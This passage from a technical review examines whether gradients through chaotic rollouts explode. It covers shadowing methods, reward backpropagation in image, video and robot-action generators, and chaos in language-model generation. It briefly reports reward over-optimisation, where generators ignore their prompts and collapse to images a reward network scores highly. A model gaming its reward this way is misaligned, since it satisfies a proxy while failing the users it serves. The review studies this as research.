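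Between these extremes, they cut the long simulation into segments of about one orbit, differentiated each one and averaged the results. The estimate was within roughly 10 per cent of the true slope and took the same amount of computation as the useless long derivative. They doubted that this would work in more complex systems, where there may be no segment length long enough for the response to develop and short enough for the derivatives to stay useful. The alternative is to change a parameter by a finite amount and run the simulation again. In *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model*, this direct method converged to a stable answer even when the currents were chaotic, while the derivative diverged. But it needs a separate run for every parameter, which is impractical for a neural network unless one perturbs all the weights together, as evolution strategies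 do.

### Least-squares shadowing

Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012), in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*, found a way to recover the slope of the long-run average from derivatives. The derivatives explode because they compare two trajectories that start at the same point. If the long-run average does not depend on the starting point, the two trajectories can start at different points.

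The freedom to choose how the starting state varies with $\theta$ can remove the derivative's exponential growth entirely. For example, under the rule $s_{t+1} = 2 s_t + \theta$, the derivative $v_t = ds_t/d\theta$ obeys $v_{t+1} = 2 v_t + 1$. If the starting state is fixed, $v_0 = 0$ and the derivative reaches $2^{50} - 1$ after 50 steps. But if the starting state moves by −1 for each unit of $\theta$, then $v_0 = -1$ and the derivative stays at −1.

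For a system $ds/dt = f(s, \theta)$ and a quantity $\ell(s)$ whose average is of interest, the method has four steps:

1. Run the system with the current $\theta$ to obtain a reference trajectory.
2. Consider all the ways in which a trajectory could move when $\theta$ changes slightly. Each consists of a displacement $v(t)$ and a small change $\eta(t)$ in the speed of its clock, which must satisfy $\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} v + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \eta f$.
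3. Choose the one that stays closest to the reference throughout, by minimising the average of $\lVert v \rVert^2 + \alpha^2 \eta^2$, where $\alpha$ balances the two terms.
4. Estimate the slope as the average of $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} v + \eta\,(\ell - \bar\ell)$ along the trajectory, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean of $\ell$.

The chosen trajectory is called a *shadow* of the reference. Its clock must be adjustable because two trajectories can follow almost the same path at slightly different speeds. According to *Least Squares Shadowing Sensitivity Analysis of a Modified Kuramoto-Sivashinsky Equation* (2013), the adjustable clock handles the direction along the motion, where the Lyapunov exponent is zero and displacements neither grow nor shrink.

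On the Lorenz system, Wang, Hu and Blonigan obtained accurate slopes from trajectories of 5,000 steps, and the error fell as one over the square root of the trajectory length. Their estimates were more accurate than those from rerunning the simulation for the same time with a different parameter value.

Solving for all time steps together takes a lot of computation. With a direct solver, the number of operations grows as $m n^3$ for $m$ steps and $n$ state variables. That is trivial for the three variables of the Lorenz system, but a simulated fluid with a million variables would need $10^{18}$ operations per time step. Iterative solvers may need far fewer. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016) reduces the computation by computing ordinary derivatives and subtracting their exploding part, which restricts the main calculation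 to the directions in which disturbances grow. Metz and colleagues note that most work on shadowing concerns differential equations and needs special solvers, so it does not fit easily into standard backpropagation software.

### When the average does not respond smoothly

Shadowing assumes that the system is *ergodic*, meaning that almost every starting state leads to the same long-run averages. It also assumes *uniform hyperbolicity*, meaning that every small displacement, apart from any component along the direction of motion, splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, at rates that never fall below a fixed minimum anywhere on the attractor. Under uniform hyperbolicity, the shadowing lemma guarantees that the changed system has a trajectory close to the original one. *Convergence of the least squares shadowing method* (2013) analyses the method assuming uniform hyperbolicity,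 and Chater, Ni and colleagues (2015) treat continuous-time systems in *Least Squares Shadowing method for sensitivity analysis of differential equations*.

Few practical systems are known to meet these conditions. Researchers often rely on the *chaotic hypothesis*, the idea that long-run averages of large, complicated systems behave well anyway. The Lorenz results lend it some support, since the method also gave good slopes for $r$ between 31 and 99.5, where the system is not hyperbolic.

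Lea and colleagues suggested that the infinite average, like a Weierstrass function, has no slope anywhere, because the derivative of the finite average grows without bound as the averaging time increases. That does not follow, since the limit of the derivatives need not be the derivative of the limit. Wang, Hu and Blonigan cite David Ruelle's proofs that the slope exists for uniformly hyperbolic systems, but those proofs do not cover the Lorenz system.

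The average stops responding smoothly at some bifurcations. In the Lorenz system, it appears to jump near $r = 24.74$, where temporary chaos becomes permanent, and again above about 90, where the system switches in and out of regular cycles. Lea and colleagues also mention a system that Edward Lorenz described in 1964, in which such jumps are so frequent that the measured slope depends on the size of the parameter change, however small. The logistic map has a similar problem because windows of regular cycles interrupt its chaotic range.

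Many training objectives also violate the ergodic assumption. Rewarding a robot for its average speed as it walks indefinitely may come close to satisfying it, but tasks where the robot must reach a goal from a particular starting point, or where the episode ends when it falls, do not. In those tasks the reward depends on where the rollout starts and on what happens at particular moments, and shadowing gets its well-behaved derivative by ignoring that information.

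## Training image, video and action generators through their sampling steps

Premise 4 is that the rollouts of real agents are chaotic enough for the first three premises to apply. Image, video and robot action generators are a convenient first test because software can compute derivatives through every step of their rollouts.

### A rollout over a fixed interval

A diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished image, while a flow-matching generator predicts a velocity. Their steps have much the same form if the diffusion model uses a deterministic sampler. The image generators in the studies below take 25 to 50 steps, and the action generators usually take ten or fewer.

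The noise level always runs from 1 to 0, so taking more steps makes each one shorter. Suppose the velocity field stretches a small displacement at a rate of 3 per unit of noise level. With $N$ steps, the total stretch is $(1 + 3/N)^N$, which is about 13.8 for 10 steps, 18.4 for 50 and 20.0 for 1,000, and approaches $e^3$, about 20.1, from below. A generator's total stretch may therefore be large, but it levels off as steps are added instead of growing exponentially. In a robot's rollout, extra steps usually mean extra time, so the growth continues.

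A generator that stops after 50 steps has no Lyapunov exponent in the strict sense, because the exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps. Researchers can still measure a finite version by dividing the logarithm of the total stretch by the number of steps.

Steps that are too coarse can create instability that the underlying flow does not have. *DEFlow* (2026) gives the example of a velocity field that shrinks every displacement at rate $\lambda$. A sampler with step size $\Delta t$ multiplies the displacement by $1 - \lambda \Delta t$ at each step, which exceeds 1 in magnitude if $\lambda > 2/\Delta t$. With $\lambda = 30$ and ten steps, the factor is −2, so the displacement grows about a thousandfold, although the exact flow would shrink it almost to nothing. With 100 steps, the factor is 0.7 and the displacement shrinks.

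### Direct reward fine-tuning in 2023

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates a reward through all 50 sampling steps of the image generator Stable Diffusion. DRaFT fits this in memory by training only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network's fixed weights, and by storing only the input of each sampling step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

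They then tried differentiating through only the last $K$ steps. The scores below come from a network trained to predict which images people prefer. Each trained version received 10,000 updates.

| Steps differentiated | Preference score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 0.303 |

The gradient's size grew with $K$. Strict clipping helped considerably for $K = 50$ but did not close the gap, while the clipping threshold made almost no difference for $K = 1$. Beyond 30 steps, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient. The longer gradient could still have been correct, because the early steps may need different changes from the last one, but the lower scores make that less likely. Full backpropagation still improved on the original model, whereas long derivative chains always failed in the Ant experiments.

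Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a different problem with full backpropagation in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Within two passes through the training data, their model produced the same image for every prompt. They attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the model ignores the prompt and produces an image that the reward network scores highly. If they are right, the problem was the reward, and the gradient was effective at increasing it. Clark and colleagues also saw their models eventually collapse to very similar high-reward images, even when they backpropagated through only a few steps.

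Prabhudesai and colleagues' remedy, AlignProp, differentiates through a random number of the final sampling steps, between 0 and 50, at each update. The last step therefore contributes to almost every update, and the first to only about one in fifty. They cite Tallec and Ollivier's random truncation, but their formula leaves out the weights that make that method unbiased.

Memory was a more basic obstacle than gradient size. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that storing the whole sampling chain for one image would take about a terabyte. Using adapters halved that, and recomputing the intermediate results instead of storing them cut it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per update.

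### What the early steps decide

Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained adapters during different parts of sampling. The early steps mainly affected what the picture showed, while the late steps mainly affected its fine detail. Differentiating through only the last steps might therefore improve texture without changing the composition.

The separation is less strict in practice because the generator uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues trained adapters through a few final steps, then applied them during only part of the sampling. The images changed substantially only if the adapters were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and applying them in the early steps also affected the result. Training through the final steps had therefore changed the early steps too, although *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that the early steps receive no reward signal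 of their own.

*LeapAlign* tested composition directly with GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects in generated images. The original model, Flux, placed objects correctly in 19.5 per cent of position tests. Two methods that train only late steps, DRaFT-LV and ReFL, raised this to 24.0 and 26.8 per cent, but their layouts still looked much like the original model's. The LeapAlign method, which also trains early steps, reached 30.3 per cent and often rearranged the whole picture.

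*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* found a smaller difference after training on general prompts instead of prompts written for GenEval. DRaFT-LV, which differentiates through only the last step, scored 68.3 overall, slightly above LeapAlign's 67.4. The advantage of differentiating through the early steps therefore seems to depend on how complex a composition the training prompts describe.

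### Reaching early steps without a long chain

Truncation replaces the product of later Jacobians with zero, so early steps receive nothing. The Jacobian of a short flow step is the identity plus a small correction, however, so one can drop the correction and keep the identity. This is what the method FlowBP-Sparse, from the same study, does. It first generates an image without computing derivatives and stores the states. It then recomputes the velocity at a random selection $\mathcal{A}$ of steps, treating the stored states as constants. The derivative of the finished image is

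$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\, \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}.$$

An early step now receives the reward's derivative directly, as if a change to the unfinished image would carry over unaltered to the final one. This gradient contains no products of Jacobians, so it cannot explode as the number of steps grows, but it leaves out how later steps would modify the change.

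LeapAlign keeps part of that reaction. It picks two random points of the stored rollout, with noise levels $\sigma_k > \sigma_j$, and connects them to the finished image by two long leaps. Let $D_k$ and $D_j$ be the derivatives of the predicted velocity at these two points with respect to the parameters, and let $M_j$ be the derivative of the velocity at the second point with respect to the unfinished image there. Differentiating the leaps gives

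$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -(\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\, D_k - \sigma_j D_j + \alpha\, \sigma_j (\sigma_k - \sigma_j)\, M_j D_k.$$

The last term is the effect of the earlier step on the later one, and $\alpha$ scales it down. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 worked best. At $\alpha = 1$, large gradients made training harder.

The cross-step term contributed little. LeapAlign raised Flux's preference score from 0.308 to 0.409, and without the term it still reached 0.406, so about 97 per cent of the gain needed no derivative between steps. The FlowBP experiments gave a similar result. On FLUX.1-dev, the preference score rose from 0.302 to 0.408 with no cross-step term, 0.412 with one scaled-down Jacobian and 0.413 with more accurate leaps. On FLUX.2-Klein-base, the score was 0.4384 without any Jacobian between steps and 0.4387 with one.

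These results support premise 1 less than they might seem to. The studies cite exploding gradients as a reason to shorten the chain, but the short chain's success shows only that the full one was unnecessary for these rewards. LeapAlign can also become unstable without a long product, because a single leap can miss the actual image by a wide margin, and the reward's derivative then passes through the wrong path. The FlowBP study observed that a large miss could coincide with a collapse in reward, and that more accurate leaps kept the miss smaller.

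*Adjoint equations* are another way to train every step. In 2024 Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues introduced Adjoint Matching, which computes the reward's derivative at the finished image and carries that vector backwards through the sampling path. At each step it trains the velocity towards a target calculated from the vector. The backward calculation uses the Jacobians of the fixed, pretrained model, so it doesn't differentiate through the whole chain with respect to the weights. But it still multiplies by one Jacobian per step, so it would not prevent an explosion caused by the pretrained model.

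Policy-gradient methods avoid the Jacobians. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, add noise to the sampling steps so that each step has a probability. They generate a group of images for each prompt and make the steps that led to the better ones more likely. *LeapAlign* reports that MixGRPO, a more efficient version, scored 72.3 overall on GenEval prompts, against 74.2 for LeapAlign. MixGRPO was better at counting, with 80.0 per cent against 72.5, and worse at positions. Using derivatives can save much computation, though. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT improved an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier policy-gradient method.

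### Gradient sizes without Lyapunov exponents

Measurements of how derivatives grow inside generators differ. *SAC Flow* (2025) trained robot policies that generate actions in four sampling steps. With an ordinary velocity network, the gradient grew sharply as it passed back through those steps, and the policy performed poorly. Redesigning the network like a gated recurrent network or a transformer kept the gradient's size almost constant, and the best version also trained well with seven and ten steps. The result shows large derivatives in individual steps, but four steps are too few to establish the long-run growth rate needed to show chaos.

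*EasyTune* (2026), a study of generators of human movement, found that the Jacobian products shrank rapidly towards zero instead of exploding, which left the noisy early steps with too little training signal. A method designed to prevent explosions would not help such a generator.

*Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) describes plans to measure the largest singular value of the velocity's Jacobian along sampling paths. Large values at single steps would not prove that the product of the steps' Jacobians grows, and the paper says it does not characterise the stability of the flow.

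Measuring the growth of the whole product is feasible. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* did this for its trained recurrent network and found an average rate of about 0.00008 per step, a change of roughly 6 per cent over 783 steps. The generator studies instead measured gradient norms or properties of single steps, or reported that training became unstable or ran out of memory. Their evidence shows that some generators have large gradients, but it doesn't establish chaos in any of them.

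### Simple Flow Gradient: ten steps to choose a robot's action

A robot with a flow policy has two nested rollouts. The inner rollout is the generator's sampling steps, which turn noise into a short block of actions. In the outer rollout, the robot carries out each block and the generator produces the next, until the task ends. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) differentiates only the inner rollout. A critic estimates the value of each block of actions, and its derivative passes back through the generator. No derivative passes through the robot or the objects it handles, so the chain has at most ten steps even with full backpropagation.

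The November 2026 study starts with policies trained to imitate demonstrations in simulated manipulation tasks, then improves them over 1.4 million robot steps. For ten-step generators, it compares two ways to propagate the gradient. One backpropagates through the last $m$ steps. The other, *endpoint prediction*, predicts the finished action in a single long step from each intermediate state in the second half of the sampling process, then scores those predictions with the critic. Every version runs the same ten-step sampler. The table gives final results averaged over four seeds. Tool hanging and transport are measured by success rate, and the kitchen task by the share of its four subtasks completed.

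| Task | Last step | Last 5 steps | All 10 steps | Endpoint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a tool | 66% | 82% | 76% | 53% |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 93% | 70% | 68% | 92% |
| Two-arm transport | 57% | not tested | not tested | 57% |

On tool hanging, training through only the last sampling step did worse than training through five. Truncation might explain the difference, but a fault in the procedure makes the comparison unreliable. Tang and colleagues limit how much the policy's actions may change per episode, and the program that enforces this limit often failed to find the right step size on this task. In the last-step runs, after a million robot steps, it cancelled the update completely in about one episode in five. They therefore draw no conclusion about how many sampling steps it is best to train through.

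The kitchen runs did not have this fault, and their longer chains did clearly worse. This is consistent with an unreliable gradient, but doubling the depth from five to ten steps changed the result by only two percentage points, and steady exponential growth should cause a larger drop. Tang and colleagues do not report a Lyapunov exponent, which could settle the question.

On the transport task, before any reward training, the pretrained policy succeeded in 52 to 54 per cent of episodes when it generated actions in two or three steps, but in only 13 per cent with ten. Reward training raised the three-step version to 81 per cent and the ten-step version to 57. With four sampling steps, final success was between 81 and 83 per cent whether the gradient passed through one, two or all four of them. The weak starting policy therefore probably explains more of the low ten-step result than truncation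 or chaos does. But a separately pretrained one-step generator started at 5 per cent and fell to zero, so fewer steps aren't always better.

The most informative experiment removed the sampling chain. Tang and colleagues trained a one-step generator that hung the tool successfully about half the time. Ordinary updates from the critic then reduced its success rate to zero, where it stayed for roughly half of the training. To see why, they froze a good critic and moved the policy one step along the critic's gradient. Changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their overall size halved the success rate. A random change to the weights had to be about a hundred times larger to alter the actions as much.

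The generator had only one step, so a chain of Jacobians cannot have caused this collapse. Limiting the change in actions per episode prevented it. At the same learning rate, the runs with and without the limit both finished at about 90 per cent, but only the limited run kept its initial ability throughout. A collapse during fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of exploding gradients unless a one-step version trained in the same way does not collapse.

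### Self Forcing: video generators trained on their own frames

A video generator that produces a few frames at a time has a much longer rollout, because each group of frames takes several sampling steps and depends on the groups before it. In standard training, the model continues from real frames. When it has to continue from frames it generated itself, their small errors can accumulate and degrade the picture.

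Self Forcing (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a video generator by having it produce whole videos, conditioning each part on its own earlier output. A loss then compares the distribution of these complete videos with a target distribution, so training covers the mistakes the generator actually makes. The generator needs only about four sampling steps per group of frames, but backpropagating through all the steps for every group would take too much memory.

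Self Forcing stops backpropagation in two places. Within a group of frames, it stops sampling at a randomly chosen step and differentiates only that last step. Between groups, it treats the stored representation of earlier frames as constant. The gradient from an error in a late frame therefore cannot directly train the model to generate earlier frames differently, though it can train the model to recover from flaws in them.

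List and colleagues' physics simulators benefited in the same way from training on their own predictions. Huang and colleagues made their cuts to save memory and did not measure a Lyapunov exponent. They acknowledge that the cuts may limit how well the model learns long-range dependencies, and that quality still declines in videos much longer than those used in training. Accumulated error could cause this decline even if nearby videos do not separate exponentially.

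### Models that loop a hidden state before answering

Some reasoning models apply the same small network to a hidden state many times before answering. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 27 million parameters and two such networks, one of which updates its state more often than the other. To save memory, training backpropagates through only the last update of each state.

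The justification assumes that the loop has settled at a fixed point $z^*$. If $J$ is the Jacobian of one update there and $B$ the direct effect of the parameters on that update, the exact derivative is

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1} B = B + JB + J^2 B + \cdots,$$

provided that the series converges. The one-step gradient keeps only $B$. This is accurate if $J$ is small, but if $J$ were the single number 0.9, the full sum would be ten times as large.

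Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, drops the assumption. She pointed out that the earlier model's state was still changing when its loop ended. Her model uses a single two-layer network with at most about 7 million parameters, and backpropagates through a full cycle of seven network calls. It solved 87.4 per cent of a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles with this gradient and 56.5 per cent with the one-step gradient. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had solved 55.0 per cent. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6 per cent and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model 40.3 per cent, but the models differ in several other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

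"Full backpropagation" here covers only a small part of the computation. The model runs two cycles without derivatives, then differentiates through a third. It repeats this up to 16 times per puzzle, cutting the derivatives between repetitions. Each repetition has its own loss against the correct answer, so the training does not depend on a single loss at the end.

Even without chaos, a longer chain can give a less accurate derivative. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) studies this in optimisation, where a loop converges to a solution and the derivative measures how that solution depends on a parameter. For example, when gradient descent on $\tfrac12 \theta x^2 - x$ starts at zero with $\theta = 1$ and step size 1.9, the distance to the solution shrinks by 10 per cent per step. Yet the error in the derivative with respect to $\theta$ rises from 1 to about 7 over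 the first ten steps, and takes about 43 steps to fall below 1 again. Every Jacobian in this loop is −0.9, so their product shrinks throughout. The error grows because the parameter acts at every step and, at first, its effects add up faster than they fade. The paper shows that a smaller step size can avoid this initial rise, but makes the loop converge more slowly in the long run.

The gain on Sudoku suggests that training through seven calls was not too many for the Tiny Recursive Model. Lengthening the cycle eventually exhausted the memory, so the experiments did not show whether a longer chain would have made the gradient explode.

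## Whether language model agents' rollouts are chaotic

Whether a language model agent's rollout is chaotic depends on which quantity is supposed to separate exponentially, because the agent passes text from one step to the next and samples that text partly at random. Researchers can at least measure how fast small differences grow in an image generator, since its steps pass on numbers.

### Hidden states, text and outcomes

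A language model represents each token, a word or fragment of a word, as a vector called an *embedding*. Each layer of the network turns these vectors into new ones, the *hidden states*. *Hidden-state sensitivity* is how much the hidden states change when an embedding changes slightly. Embeddings and hidden states are made of real numbers, so the Jacobian of the hidden states with respect to the embeddings exists.

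*Text divergence* is how much two outputs differ after a tiny change, such as one different token or a rounding error. Researchers usually measure it under *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable token, so that random draws cannot cause the difference. *Outcome sensitivity* is how much such a change alters the probabilities of the final results, such as the chance that a repaired program passes its tests.

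Text fits the definition of chaos badly. Two different texts must differ by at least one token, and because a model only adds to the end of its text, each new token creates at most one more position where two outputs disagree. The number of such positions can therefore grow at most linearly with the length of the output. Tools can cause larger jumps, since a single wrong character may stop a program from compiling and produce pages of error messages.

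Training maximises an average over outcomes, so only outcome sensitivity affects it directly. Suppose two runs of a coding agent repair the same bug in 60 steps. They agree for the first five steps, then one searches for a function's name while the other opens the test file, and after that every line of their histories differs. Text divergence is close to its maximum, but both repairs pass the same tests and earn the same reward.

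A small change to the weights can change the average success rate only slightly, even when the two branches lead to different results. Suppose an agent produces a working repair in 70 per cent of runs when it searches first, and in 20 per cent when it opens the test file first. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of searching first from 0.50 to 0.51, the success rate rises from 45 to 45.5 per cent.

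A small change to an agent's weights can have only a limited effect on its success rate over a whole rollout. Suppose the versions before and after the change attempt the same task with the same random numbers. Suppose also that they choose different next tokens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ whenever their histories agree, and that tools respond identically to identical commands. After $T$ tokens, the two histories are still the same with probability at least $1 - T\varepsilon$, so the success rates can differ by at most $T\varepsilon$, whatever happens after the first different token. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 10,000 tokens, that is one percentage point. This limit grows linearly with the length of the rollout rather than exponentially.

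This argument holds only if the agent samples its tokens randomly. A model gives each possible token a score, called a *logit*, and divides the logits by a *temperature* before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens are tied, raising one logit by 0.001 shifts their probabilities by 0.00025 at temperature 1, but by 0.025 at temperature 0.01. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same change can switch the token with certainty. A greedy agent's result on a task can therefore jump when its weights change slightly, while a sampling agent's success rate changes smoothly. The success rate may still change steeply, and its slope may be hard to estimate from a limited number of runs.

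### Exponential growth without discrete tokens

The clearest case of chaos in a language model comes from a loop that never chooses a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed and the model kept only the latest average, so each step applied the same smooth function. For a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, its Jacobian is

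$$J = \frac{1}{\tau}\, \Sigma\, J_{\text{net}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities, and $J_{\text{net}}$ is the derivative of the network's final hidden state. $\Sigma$ is large when several dissimilar tokens compete and nearly zero when one token dominates.

Jones found chaos in models from three families, including some with about 70 billion parameters. In one region of settings for the smallest model, 30 per cent gave a positive exponent and no repeating cycle. About three quarters of a random sample of these stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. The rest were long transients that eventually settled into cycles.

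Jones then ran each loop twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding. In 190 of 192 chaotic loops, the two runs drifted apart by more than 1 per cent, close to the step predicted from the loop's exponent. In 182 of 192 periodic loops, the runs stayed within 1 per cent of each other for all 1,500 steps. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, typical of one set of chaotic loops, a relative rounding error of $10^{-16}$ grows to 1 per cent in about 107 steps. This is exponential growth over many orders of magnitude in a bounded system, as the definition of chaos requires.

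But Jones stresses that the loop is not ordinary text generation, and that choosing a token fundamentally changes the dynamics. Choosing a token removes any small difference that does not change the choice. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $\Sigma$ vanishes faster than $1/\tau$ grows wherever one token clearly leads, so the Jacobian shrinks to zero. In the greedy limit, the loop can feed back only finitely many vectors and must eventually repeat.

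### Small changes and close choices

Ordinary token generation behaves differently. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings and compared the texts that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated under greedy decoding. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens while their hidden states stayed close or moved closer. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly.

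Exponential curves fitted these separations poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference. They conclude that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent, but they still interpret the behaviour as a sign of chaos.

The network's structure may explain why the exponential growth is missing. While the tokens agree, a change in the prompt can affect a later hidden state only by passing up through this model's 28 layers. Attention, the part of each layer that combines information from earlier tokens, can carry the change across thousands of tokens at once. But no path contains more than 28 layers, so the chain of Jacobians does not get longer as the text does. Jones's loop, by contrast, feeds its numerical output back into the first layer, so every step adds a full set of layers to the chain.

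The delay before the first different token may then be only the wait for a close choice. Suppose a perturbation shifts the logits by a roughly constant amount, enough to reverse one choice in 1,000. The first difference would appear after about 1,000 tokens. A perturbation ten times smaller would reverse about one choice in 10,000, so the first difference would take ten times as long to appear. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per step, the same reduction would add only about 23 steps to the delay.

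Testing this requires perturbations of widely different sizes, but Jaca and colleagues could use only sizes from 0.00025 to 0.0005. This twofold range is too narrow to show exponential growth across scales. The model's 16-bit arithmetic hid much smaller perturbations, and much larger ones could alter the first token.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. With very short windows (beyond a single token), the runs diverged almost at once, and with long ones they diverged after a delay. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the altered prompt moved out of reach before any output token had changed. Jaca and colleagues take this as evidence that attention carries the growing perturbation, but the same results would also be expected if the perturbation stayed in the prompt without growing.

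Their other evidence includes plots of when the hidden states return close to earlier ones and estimates of the trajectories' fractal dimension. These show irregular structure but don't measure how fast two runs separate. In the last layer, the structure they associate with deterministic chaos broke down when the model sampled tokens at temperature 0.6.

The survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, published in November 2026, states that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation. Yet its summary table marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two statements are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured when and how abruptly texts separate without obtaining a reliable exponent, and Jones obtained exponents for a loop without discrete tokens. The survey suggests computing the missing exponent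 with QR decompositions, but these need a Jacobian from one generation step to the next, which does not exist because choosing a discrete token is not differentiable.

The survey's own experiments show that a long rollout can fail because its dynamics are too stable, with generation converging instead of diverging. With GPT-2, an early language model, 68 per cent of 200-token texts sampled at temperature 0.3 ended in a loop that repeated the same words, but none did at temperature 0.9 or above. At temperature 0.2, a small reasoning model kept returning to the same step of a maths problem, slightly reworded, and 13 of 18 attempts ran out of tokens.

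### Rounding errors in ordinary use

Greedy decoding may produce different text from the same prompt, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on which other requests a graphics processor handles at the same time. Jaca and colleagues cite 2025 work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showing that these effects can change the output.

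*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors through the layers of two models during the calculation of a single token. Changes to the prompt's embeddings had three kinds of effect, depending on the size of the change. For one prompt, changes below about $10^{-10}$ were rounded away, leaving the final hidden state identical to the last bit. Just above that size, the hidden state jumped by an amount that hardly depended on the direction of the change. For changes of size 0.1, the response depended on direction roughly as the Jacobian predicts.

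At very small scales, the computed hidden state changes in steps rather than smoothly. Islam and colleagues could recover the underlying slope by averaging over small random changes. A single calculation gave a sensitivity above 900 in one direction, although the true maximum was 615. Averaging 100 calculations brought the estimate close to 600.

They call the jumps chaotic, but a single calculation has a fixed number of layers and therefore no long-run exponent. Some of their sensitivities are in the millions because they divide a small jump by a far smaller change in the input. Across their test prompts, the average gap between the two highest logits stayed above 0.5, so these jumps would rarely have changed the chosen token. Rounding matters mainly when the top two tokens are almost tied. When they constructed such an input, moving it by $10^{-10}$ changed which token ranked first about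 16 per cent of the time.

Jones tested how often this changes a final answer by giving a seven-billion-parameter model 256 school maths problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. Under greedy decoding with written-out reasoning, 2.3 per cent of the answers changed. For three reasoning models that sampled their tokens using the same random numbers in both runs, between 10 and 22 per cent of answers changed.

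All 132 of those changes came from problems where at least one run hit a length limit, and none came from the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits. Problems with shorter runs may also be easier, so this does not show that long reasoning is unaffected by rounding. When Jones raised the reasoning limit from 1,536 to 4,096 steps, one of the models still changed 17 per cent of its answers on 128 problems, although Jones had also altered other settings.

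Jones also checked whether chaos in the averaged loop is associated with worse answers in ordinary sampling. On 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower for prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for difficulty. In a second test, adding a small fixed vector to the model's hidden states changed the dynamics of 508 of 1,000 loops. Accuracy under the chaotic and non-chaotic settings differed by 0.36 percentage points, within the statistical uncertainty.

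### Long reasoning with an assumed exponent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use chaos to explain why long chains of reasoning fail. They treat reasoning as a state that receives random noise at each step, while the model's Jacobian amplifies earlier errors. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise per step and $\lambda$ the Lyapunov exponent, a chain that starts without error has after $N$ steps an error variance of about

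$$\sigma^2\, \frac{e^{2\lambda N} - 1}{e^{2\lambda} - 1}.$$

The chain stops being useful when this variance reaches $\Psi$, the largest tolerable value. If $\Psi = 100\sigma^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that happens after about 16 steps. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the limit rises only to 100 steps, because noise accumulates even when nothing amplifies it. Reasoning that breaks down beyond a certain length is therefore not evidence of chaos. With $\lambda = -0.1$, the variance would level off at about $5.5\sigma^2$ and never reach $\Psi$.

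Li and colleagues assume a positive exponent without measuring it. Their system, Halo, estimates how fast errors accumulate from *attention entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its attention widely over the earlier text. The estimate is a linear formula with calibrated constants. When the running total of these estimates passes a threshold, the model summarises its reasoning so far and continues from only the question and the summary.

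On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems that took about 28 reasoning steps on average, Halo raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.5 to 42.7 per cent. However, CoT-Valve, which trains models to reason more briefly, reached 40.2 per cent with fewer tokens and without estimating stability. Most of Halo's gain may therefore come from keeping the text short.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that Halo raised the success rate of a Llama model of the same size on the same benchmark from 76.8 to 83.4 per cent. They do not reconcile the two sets of figures.

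### Whether agents recover from their mistakes

Agents that use tools can also receive information that corrects them. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) tracked such agents through puzzles, customer-service tasks and simulated households. At each step they worked out what the agent's history implied about the task, such as which subgoals were complete, and compared this with the true state. Their basic measure is therefore how far an agent is from the true state, rather than how far apart two almost identical runs are.

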